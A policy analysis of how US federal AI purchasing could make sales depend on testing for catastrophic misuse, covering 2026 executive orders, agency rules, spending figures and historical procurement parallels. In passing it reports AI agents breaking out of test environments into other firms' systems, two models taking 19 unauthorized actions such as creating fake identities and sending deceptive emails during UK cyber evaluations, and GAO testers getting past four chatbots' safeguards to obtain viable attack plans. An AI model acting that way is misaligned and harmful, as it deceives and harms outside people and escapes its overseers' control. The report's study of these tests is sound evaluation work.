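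President Trump replaced NSM-25 on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds it "and associated guidance". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. Testing can continue, because Anthropic and OpenAI signed their agreements before NSM-25 existed and an agency can keep sending experts to a taskforce without a presidential instruction. But the instruction to test for biological and nuclear risks is no longer in force, and the public text of NSPM-11 does not restate it.

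NSPM-11 makes sales depend on a vendor's conduct. Defense and intelligence agencies must, as far as the law permits, terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. In its client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring says it expects the policies to become contract requirements.

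The policies concern whether the government can depend on the product. AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It must not embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. Companies must not be able to disable a system the government depends on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer could decline every test of whether its model would help someone with biological weapons without plainly breaking any of these policies.

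The rule on changes could slow a safety fix. Suppose CAISI finds that a model gives useful advice on nerve agents, and the developer wants to add a filter. The developer can add it overnight for the public, but would need approval before adding it to a military system if the filter counts as a material change. The rule is reasonable for a commander who cannot have software changing during an operation, but it means that both the developer and the government have to act on the test result.

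NSPM-11 also required the defense secretary, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work within 120 days, by early October. The methods could include dangerous-capability evaluations, but the memorandum's only examples are the verification and upkeep of high-security systems.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

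Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed the order that now governs the newest part of the government's testing. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
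2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

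The 30 days come before the model is released to trusted partners, which may happen before it is released to the public. A bank or power company could then have some time to repair its systems before criminals get the same model.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. Section 3 also says it doesn't authorize a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the government defines covered models narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

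Some gaps are in the order itself. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role, although NIST's CAISI has the most experience testing across several kinds of weapon. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that CISA is ready for its part, because the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. The America First Policy Institute points to models that companies use internally and never disclose, which it regards as the most capable in the world. It wants companies to disclose these models whatever their stage of development.

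The order does not require developers to take part in order to sell to federal agencies, or tell agencies to prefer those that do. Tillipman predicts that agencies will start to give participating developers credit and later require participation, but this prediction is based on how FedRAMP grew, not on anything in the order. The order does offer a smaller commercial reward, because it tells Homeland Security to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, which could bring a participating developer new customers.

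### How the order has worked since August

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On August 4, officials discussed the finished version with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only companies in the process were to receive the details, and that nobody outside it knew whether allied governments could become trusted partners.

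Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, and that the companies at the August meeting agreed to it. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials reportedly want to receive models in nearly finished form, keep each one in a high-security environment, log access to it in detail and limit its use by the developer's employees during the review. The last measure addresses what companies do with their own unreleased models, which many proposals for overseeing AI ignore.

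Models with open weights appear to fall outside the framework. The government can test them without anyone's permission once they are public, as it did with Kimi K3, but by then it is too late to delay their release. Some smaller developers told Nolan they worry that customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

Critics attacked the secrecy on several grounds. Americans for Responsible Innovation said a rulebook that only the companies can read will not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work publicly.

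Secrecy also makes the framework hard to use in a purchase. A contracting officer cannot ask bidders to meet a threshold that neither the officer nor most of the bidders may see. The officer could ask for a letter confirming that a developer took part, but it would not show whether the test went well.

By late August the NSA wanted access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

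The White House also discussed further safety measures with companies that summer, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that technology companies were pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing". This is the best public sign that developers connect their safety work to their government sales. But it describes what companies hoped to gain, and a vendor trying to please a customer can choose which safety measures to offer.

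The talks led to a public promise on September 29, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The commitment is a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump issued another executive order the same day. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A company that breaks a "morally binding" promise by skipping an audit faces some embarrassment, but if the audit were a condition of purchase, the company would also put its government contracts at risk.

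The administration has used stronger measures at least once, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. A developer deciding whether to join a voluntary program will probably take that into account, and may want the government's goodwill even if it sells nothing to agencies.

### Work that would happen without a sale

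The largest developers test for catastrophic misuse under their own policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each identify dangerous capabilities to test for and safeguards to add when a model reaches them. These policies apply to a new model even if no government buys it, although each company can rewrite its own.

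Some laws now require part of this work, chiefly the EU's AI Act, California's 2025 law on frontier developers and South Korea's Article 32. These duties depend on the model's capabilities or size and on where the company does business. When a developer sends an agency a system card containing a biological evaluation, the evaluation probably exists because of these policies and laws.

### Governments that buy the evaluation itself

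A government can also pay contractors to produce evidence about dangerous models. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office invited bids for technical help on AI safety, worth about €9.08 million and divided into six lots. Three covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's effective direction. Two covered manipulation and wider social risks, and the last covered software for testing AI agents. The contractors were to analyze how each kind of harm could occur, build evaluations and keep the office informed as the risks changed.

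The public money here pays the testers, whose work the AI Office can use to enforce the AI Act. A developer is subject to that enforcement because it offers a model in Europe. Its test results neither help it win contracts with European ministries nor exclude it from them.

Britain's AI Security Institute does much of its testing with its own staff, under voluntary access agreements with developers. The institute's predecessor, a taskforce set up in 2023, received an initial £100 million from the government and brought in specialists such as Gryphon Scientific for the life sciences and Trail of Bits for cybersecurity. The institute has since offered grants through an £8.5 million program on systemic safety, a £5 million Challenge Fund with up to £200,000 per project, and the Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million. Most of the grants pay for research on safeguards and on keeping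 AI under control rather than tests of particular products.

The advantage of buying evaluations directly, rather than asking vendors for them, is that the government chooses the questions and keeps the results. It can also test models from developers who would never bid for a contract. But a contractor still needs the developer's help to get access to a version of a closed model without safeguards. The evaluation also won't lead to changes in the model unless the developer cares about the result, which a regulator or a large customer could ensure.

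This testing is also too dangerous for most purchasing offices to attempt. Nolan reports that in July 2026 two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during the British institute's cyber evaluations. These included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. It is now building stricter network controls and live monitoring.

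### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

GAO took a much simpler approach in spring 2026, posing as an ordinary user. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to describe how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security or the economy. Its staff tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers. They tested two of the models with a scenario about a bomb and the other two with one about economic damage. GAO then asked outside experts whether the resulting plans would work.

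GAO's tester obtained information that could help with an attack from all four models, in under 12 hours each, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Experts judged the results viable. Every service refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the tester got past the protections on each. GAO published the findings on November 18 as GAO-27-108814. It withheld the prompts and the working details, and it did not identify which model produced which plan.

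The companies answered that they have policies against such misuse, that models make mistakes, and that no technology can stop every bad use. All four said their products had improved since the test. Anthropic added that it designs its safeguards assuming any one of them can fail, and it disputed the comparison between the models. That objection is fair, because one test per model, with different scenarios, cannot show which product is safest. Representatives of one company told GAO that about a third of more than 300 prompts had drawn harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections toward something less harmful. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the testers had still obtained what they wanted.

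FedScoop does not mention a comparison group that tried to make the same plans with a search engine and no AI. Without one, GAO's test does not measure how much the models added, which a full dangerous-capability evaluation would try to measure. The test is better evidence about safeguards, because it shows that a determined person could get past them on four leading products within a day.

Federal agencies buy from all four developers. The versions that agencies use may behave differently from the ones GAO tested, and a stranger's ability to misuse the same product does not endanger a caseworker who uses it to draft letters. But the test shows that a company can meet the civilian purchasing rules while its public product has this weakness. M-26-04 calls for a system card from the vendor, but not for information on whether a tester with a consumer account can get past the safeguards that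 the card describes.

Agencies cannot easily use the findings to choose a supplier, because GAO concealed the models' names in the results. GAO also cannot remove a vendor from a federal contract. It covered purchasing in its April report and misuse by outsiders in its November report, but neither report covers both. Congress could connect the two subjects. Hassan is expected to lead the Senate committee that oversees federal purchasing when Democrats take control of the chamber.

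### Making the tests a condition of eligibility

The eligibility review that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would directly tie sales to testing for catastrophic misuse, and the public standard that Tillipman wants at CAISI could do the same. In May 2026, officials discussed a similar plan to have the Pentagon lead safety tests of AI before federal, state and local governments used it, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). That plan concerned security vulnerabilities that a model might bring into government, and the executive order Trump signed the next month left it out.

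An eligibility rule could take several forms, which differ greatly in what they demand.

| To be eligible, a developer must | What the agency checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| let government specialists test its models | a list of participating developers | a developer can do badly and stay on the list |
| let the agency see the results in confidence | whether they cover the version on sale | few agencies can interpret them |
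| fix or explain serious findings by a deadline | confirmation from the specialists | repeat tests take scarce staff |
| keep each model below a set level of risk | pass or fail | experts have not agreed on the level |

The case for such a rule is partly that present arrangements are fragile. A developer can leave a voluntary agreement, and an administration can stop publishing results or lose interest in a subject. A purchase condition is public, and a company that breaks it can lose money. The condition could also cover biological, chemical and nuclear risks, which Executive Order 14409 does not. It would also protect a careful developer from losing a sale to a rival that saved time by refusing to be tested. The October Senate bill on large defense contractors would do less because it requires reports on known problems but not tests.

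GAO's results give opponents a serious objection to a pass mark, though not to the first three designs in the table. If passing meant that no tester could get around the safeguards, all four models would have failed in the spring, and agencies would have had to give up leading products or grant waivers to everyone. Such broad waivers would soon make the rule meaningless.

A second objection is that the government might abuse the power. A federal court found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and CAISI's staff now report to the White House. A company barred from federal business by a classified score would find it very hard to prove that the score was wrong or the motive political. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies a related weakness in Executive Order 14409, under which the NSA's director both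 sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory make independent assessments, while cleared agencies keep the final decision, as in FedRAMP. These centers don't depend on developers' money and already have secure facilities.

The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. It says that safety claims about AI rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by firms they select. This is overstated, given CAISI's 40 evaluations, but it is nearly true of the safety claims that an ordinary purchasing office receives.

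A rule that ties sales to test results could also make developers less cooperative. Developers now give CAISI models without safeguards partly because a bad result leads to a private conversation. If they could lose every federal customer over the same result, their lawyers would want to limit what the testers see. The rule would therefore have to specify the testers' access. It would work better if developers lost eligibility for refusing a test or ignoring a finding rather than for having a capable model.

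Delay is the administration's main concern. NSPM-11 directs defense and intelligence agencies to bring in the most advanced models quickly, and a 30-day review of every update would prevent that. Reviewing developers instead of individual models, as Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests, would help. So would letting an agency use a new version during testing if the developer has taken part before. Either way, CAISI, which ABC News describes as tiny, would need more staff to test every vendor's models without creating a queue.

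The order's bar on licensing would not prevent such a rule, because the bar concerns permission to develop, publish, release or distribute a model and limits only what Section 3 authorizes. A developer that refused the test could still sell to everyone except the government. Thierer would probably still consider the rule a de facto license, and it would differ little from one for a company that sells mainly to agencies.

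A duty to take part would mostly make an existing promise binding for the five developers that had CAISI agreements in May 2026. It would require more of a company such as Meta, which signed the September commitment but was not one of the five, and of smaller developers that no government specialist has yet examined.

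## Whether government spending is large enough to change vendors' testing

An eligibility rule works only if a developer would rather accept the tests than lose its government sales. For the largest developers, those sales are a small part of revenue. Governments have changed whole markets while making only a minority of purchases, for example by buying computers that use less electricity. They have also failed to do so, and the most instructive failure was in computer security.

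### How much the government spends on AI

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counted 1,743 new US federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had legally committed ("obligated") $7.2 billion under these contracts. The contracts' potential value was $91.8 billion, almost 13 times as much.

Most of the potential value is in contracts that price each order separately, under which a vendor earns money only when an agency places an order. The obligated amount is therefore a better guide to what vendors could lose now than the contract ceilings, which suggest what they hope to earn later.

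The AI obligations average about $2.8 billion a year over the period. Federal contracts totaled about $793 billion in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026), so AI's share was roughly a third of 1 percent.

The Defense Department held 98.9 percent of the potential value, which leaves about $1.1 billion for all civilian agencies. OMB's rules on system cards and GSA's AI clause mainly cover civilian purchases, so the most detailed public conditions on AI vendors apply to a very small part of the market.

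These totals depend heavily on the method. GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) put AI obligations at $5.6 billion over three fiscal years, with growth of only 6 percent. Denford and colleagues found just $675 million for January 2022 to September 2023. Searching contract descriptions for "AI" misses a chatbot included in an ordinary software subscription, but counts the full value of a large project in which AI may be a minor part.

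### How much of it matters to a model developer

Large established vendors now dominate federal AI contracts by value. Booz Allen Hamilton, Palantir and Accenture Federal Services had entered the market by the previous count. Companies like these often act as integrators.

An integrator may depend heavily on government customers. Palantir earned more than half of its 2024 revenue from them, according to its annual report, so it has to take a new purchase condition seriously. But it needs the model developer's help to get a dangerous-capability evaluation. It can ask the developer for results or switch to another model, and the developer will weigh the threat of losing Palantir's business against its own revenue.

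The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The table compares three amounts of government money with that figure.

| Government money | Amount | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The Defense Department's commitment to OpenAI at signing in 2025 | $2 million | 0.004% |
| The ceiling of that agreement, if the department spent it all in one year | $200 million | 0.4% |
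| One year of all the AI obligations counted by Denford and colleagues | $2.8 billion | 5.6% |

OpenAI earns $200 million in about a day and a half. The last row shows a deliberately extreme case in which OpenAI receives every federal dollar in the count, including the money that now goes to integrators.

For a smaller developer that earns $100 million a year, a $20 million contract would be a fifth of revenue. The government therefore has the most financial influence over specialized companies and integrators, and the least over the developers whose models are most likely to help with catastrophic misuse.

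### What happens when the price is a dollar

GSA's OneGov program negotiates software deals for the whole government. In August 2025 it reached agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged an agency $1 for a year, and Google charged 47 cents. The following month, xAI charged 42 cents. Denford and colleagues put the number of federal agencies at 441, so a vendor charging $1 would have collected $441 if every agency had bought its product.

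A buyer can usually enforce a condition by withholding payment, but withholding $1 puts no real pressure on a vendor. Financial penalties tied to the price are also small. Under GSA's October clause, the cap on a contractor's decommissioning costs would be 25 cents on a $1 order. The government can still cancel the order, but cancelling hurts a vendor only if it wants something other than the fee.

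Vendors probably want the future sales that federal contracts can lead to. The nominal prices were temporary, and an agency whose staff have used one chatbot for a year may pay much more to keep it. A federal customer is also a useful reference when selling to cautious companies. Once one developer had offered a nominal price, its competitors risked losing those future sales by charging more.

Officials told GAO about a proposal to license targeting software for a new Army combat vehicle at a full price of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Army rejected it and began looking for cheaper licenses, which it could do because it did not yet depend on the product. A senior GSA official also warned agencies, in comments to GAO, against committing to the AI equivalent of AltaVista, a search engine that Google overtook.

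Low prices weaken the usual remedies, but they also suggest that vendors badly want federal users. A company willing to give up nearly all of its fee might have agreed to share confidential test results. GSA could have asked for a smaller discount and better evidence about the models.

### Why influence can exceed the share of revenue

A developer deciding whether to run a test for the government has to compare the cost of the test with the value of the sale. The developer's total revenue matters much less. The European Commission's €9.08 million budget for technical help with AI safety, which covered several kinds of harm, roughly indicates what such work costs. A contract that actually paid $200 million would cover that amount many times over.

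The developer also needs to run the evaluation only once for each model, however many customers use it. If the government and the public use the same model, a test for one buyer gives information about the risk to everyone.

The calculation is different for a condition that affects the developer's whole business. Suppose a rule delays a new model by 30 days, and the model would have raised the developer's $50 billion in annual revenue by 5 percent. The delay costs about $205 million in sales, slightly more than the ceiling of a 2025 defense agreement. Government sales may therefore be enough to pay for an extra test, but not for a long delay or a change that makes the product worse for every other customer.

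The government's opinion of a vendor can also influence private buyers, who may be no better than a government purchasing office at judging a biology evaluation. So far, the best evidence of this influence involves government disapproval of a vendor.

### What Anthropic told the courts it could lose

When Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply-chain risk in March 2026, its executives estimated the cost of exclusion. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their main claims:

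- **Defense Department.** Anthropic expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected contracts. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue might be at risk from the department's work alone.
- **Contractors and partners.** The company could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and others that depend on the department. One partner had already switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, ending expected sales of more than $100 million.
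- **Private customers.** The dispute disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million combined. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company halved a $10 million one. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

Rao estimated that the measures together could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the lost revenue would be more than 13 times the $150 million in defense contracts. The multiple would be smaller if the direct loss is closer to the hundreds of millions of dollars that Rao cited.

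The company made these estimates while asking a court for urgent relief, so it had reason to stress the damage. Its lawyer gave a wider range, from hundreds of millions to multiple billions, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. The district court blocked the measures within weeks, before anyone could see whether the worst forecasts were right.

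Much of the feared loss depended on how customers understood Hegseth's threat to bar defense contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that most legal experts thought the statute did not support such a ban, and Anthropic said the formal designation covered only work on defense contracts. Even a narrower rule is costly for contractors, because they have to find out where they use the product. Microsoft, which had built Anthropic's models into services for the Pentagon, told the court that this obligation created urgent compliance costs.

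An ordinary eligibility rule would probably have weaker effects. A developer that skipped a test would lose federal sales, and perhaps sales through contractors, but a bank would have less reason to worry about a missing test than about an official finding that the company threatened national security. Anthropic also resisted the threat, going to court rather than giving up its two restrictions. A developer might more readily accept a test that costs a few million dollars and doesn't conflict with its principles.

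### Computers that sleep and cars with airbags

In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency created the Energy Star label for computers and monitors that switched to a sleep mode of 30 watts or less when idle. Manufacturers saw little demand for low-power features. The marketing department at one large company had advised product developers not to bother with them, according to ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* (2012).

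President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy Energy Star computers in April 1993. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment*, called the government the world's largest purchaser of computer equipment. By the end of 1994, more than 2,000 models qualified, and every major manufacturer had joined the program. Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues say in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power* that participation rose "almost overnight" after the order.

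The timing strongly suggests that the order mattered, but there is no similar market without the order to compare against. The label was new and might have spread anyway, though surely more slowly. Both accounts also come from people close to the government's energy programs.

The order had several advantages. The Alliance to Save Energy, an advocacy group, puts federal buyers at about 10 percent of sales of energy-using products. That is far more than their share of a leading AI developer's revenue. Laptops already had the necessary technology. Anyone with a power meter could check the result, and private customers saved electricity.

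A 2001 order on standby power, the electricity a device uses when switched off but plugged in, had similar advantages. Harris and colleagues estimated that a redesign usually cost no more than $1 per device and saved about $10 of electricity over the device's life. They projected that after five years the policy would save federal agencies 230 gigawatt-hours a year and all US consumers nearly 4,000. Most of the expected benefit came from manufacturers selling the improved product to everyone.

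Federal purchases of cars with airbags were much smaller. GSA and NHTSA, the US auto-safety regulator, bought 5,000 model-year 1985 Ford Tempos with driver airbags. GSA later bought another 1,500, and the Defense Department bought 300. Only Ford bid on the first order.

The purchases were too small to change the car market through sales, but they produced evidence about how airbags performed. Across the government's test fleets, which also included 539 police cars retrofitted with airbags, airbags inflated in 167 crashes. NHTSA knew of no airbag that had failed to inflate as designed. By July 1988, Chrysler was making driver airbags standard in six car lines, according to Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988). But federal rules were about to require automatic crash protection in all new cars, so the purchases alone cannot explain Chrysler's decision.

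GSA could contribute in the same way, even with a small AI budget, by publishing the results of its tests for USAi.

### Green buildings in California

The most careful study of how public purchasing affects private buyers is about buildings. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examines whether private developers registered more buildings under LEED, a standard run by a nonprofit group, in California cities that required green design only for municipal buildings.

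Cities that adopt green policies may have greener residents and builders to begin with. To reduce this problem, Simcoe and Toffel compared 26 adopting cities with 180 others that had similar populations and similar shares of Toyota Priuses among their cars. Adopting cities had 2.1 more private LEED registrations for each year after adoption, an increase of about 30 percent over the average. Neighboring cities without a policy had 12 percent more registrations than their own comparison group.

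The neighboring cities matter because they had no green building policy that might have led officials to favor such projects when issuing permits. The results were weaker when the study followed cities before and after adoption. The effect remained statistically significant in neighboring cities, but in the adopting cities it was still positive and could have been due to chance.

Simcoe and Toffel think the policies helped break a deadlock. Architects and contractors had little reason to learn the standard until developers wanted it, and developers were reluctant to use it until they could find trained people. Municipal projects gave these professionals reliable work. The number of LEED-accredited professionals grew by 10 percent in neighboring cities and by 22 percent in adopting cities, although the second estimate is less certain.

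Independent AI evaluators may face a similar deadlock. A laboratory will hesitate to hire biologists and build secure facilities without customers, and a developer cannot easily commission an outside evaluation if few laboratories can do one. A government requirement could give these laboratories enough work to start, and private customers or insurers could then use them too.

The building study's results may not apply to AI testing. Governments paid for 26 percent of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, private owners could expect lower energy bills or higher rents, and LEED was just becoming the leading standard. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results to markets where the government buys little, the investment brings few direct benefits, and the standards are already mature. Standards for testing AI for catastrophic misuse are not mature, but the government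 buys little of what AI vendors sell, and the testing brings few direct benefits.

They add that a rule with a sharp cutoff can lower quality if suppliers that would have done better settle for just passing. A pass mark for AI safeguards could likewise lead the most careful developers to do only enough to pass.

### The Orange Book and "C2 by '92"

Computer security is the closest historical parallel to AI testing because government specialists evaluated commercial software for buyers who couldn't judge it themselves. In 1983 a Defense Department center at the NSA published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for rating products from C1 to A1. C2 required basic features such as access permissions and records of who did what. The B and A classes also required products to enforce secrecy labels automatically, and the higher levels required stronger proof that the design was correct.

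Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recounts that officials expected vendors to begin with a C2 security rating and then move up. Few did, and by October 1990 evaluators had given 13 products a C2 rating and only three a rating of B2 or higher, according to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*. The computer company Digital Equipment canceled a high-security product that year because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 system and then gave it to a security consulting firm.

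Part of the problem was that even agencies that were supposed to require rated products tended to buy whatever was available and worked with their existing systems. The National Academies examined 30 federal requests for proposals from around 1989 and found that five had no security requirements. An Air Force purchasing office dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no product met it. A vendor could reasonably conclude that an unrated product would sell just as well.

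The evaluations were also slow and unpredictable. In 1990 the center was finishing about five a year, and a rating often arrived after the vendor had replaced the product. Vendors and evaluators disagreed about what the criteria meant. An entry in one discussion defined "security relevant" as anything "the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also began to demand more design documents for the lower classes than vendors had expected.

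A more modest target worked better. A 1987 directive with the slogan "C2 by '92" gave agencies five years to install C2 protections on multiuser systems that held classified or sensitive information. Evaluators completed two to four evaluations a year from 1984 to 1991, compared with 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995, though some of the later evaluations covered new versions of the same product. Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems, so agencies had difficulty avoiding a rated one.

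Private customers received the same C2 features because they bought the same products. Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before its publication and later worked at Microsoft, leaves open whether vendors would have added those features anyway. Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how vendors built software.

More evaluations did not clearly make software safer. When researchers began finding large numbers of security flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products proved no more secure than the rest. In 2014 the American successor program decided that broad evaluations of operating systems did not provide enough security to justify their cost.

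### Which of these features AI purchasing shares

| Case | Government's weight as a buyer | What private customers gained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Star computers | About 10 percent of sales of energy-using products | Lower electricity bills | All major manufacturers joined by the end of 1994 |
| Cars with airbags | A few thousand cars | Protection in crashes | Evidence that airbags worked, but regulation was also on its way |
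| Green buildings | 26 percent of maintenance and repair construction | Lower energy costs or higher rents | About 30 percent more private registrations |
| Orange Book, C2 | Too small to change how vendors built software, in Lipner's view | Basic security features | Many more evaluations after the 1987 directive |
| Orange Book, B2 and above | The same | Controls that few of them wanted | Major vendors gave up |
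| AI tests for catastrophic misuse | 0.4 percent of OpenAI's revenue for a $200 million contract | Little direct benefit | No US rule makes sales depend on them |

The government's share of the market does not explain all these results, since the same government backed both C2 and B2. C2 succeeded because vendors could afford to meet it with their standard product, and because agencies eventually had few unrated products to choose from. B2 required a different product that private customers would not buy.

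A duty to let government specialists test a model is similar to C2 in cost, because the leading developers already run such tests and could submit the same model they sell to everybody. A rule requiring a model to stay below a set level of risk would be more like B2 if complying meant removing useful abilities or delaying a release. Government sales at their present size would be unlikely to persuade a large developer to do either.

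AI testing lacks a measurement as simple as the one that helped Energy Star, which was whether a monitor stayed below 30 watts. Specialists still argue about how much help from a model is too much. Developers also release new models far faster than computer companies replaced operating systems in the 1980s, when a product took three to six years to develop. If evaluators spent as long on each model as they did on Orange Book products, agencies would again have to choose between an outdated product and an unrated one.

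Private demand for tested models is also weaker than demand for efficient computers. An efficient computer saves its buyer money every month, while misuse of a model mostly harms people other than the customer. Some customers may still prefer a tested model because they fear lawsuits or bad publicity.

Agencies' behavior so far looks more like the early Orange Book years than like the period of "C2 by '92", the 1987 directive that gave agencies a common minimum and a deadline. GSA kept Grok off USAi while other parts of the government continued to buy it. A developer has much more reason to prepare for a test if it expects every agency to insist on it.
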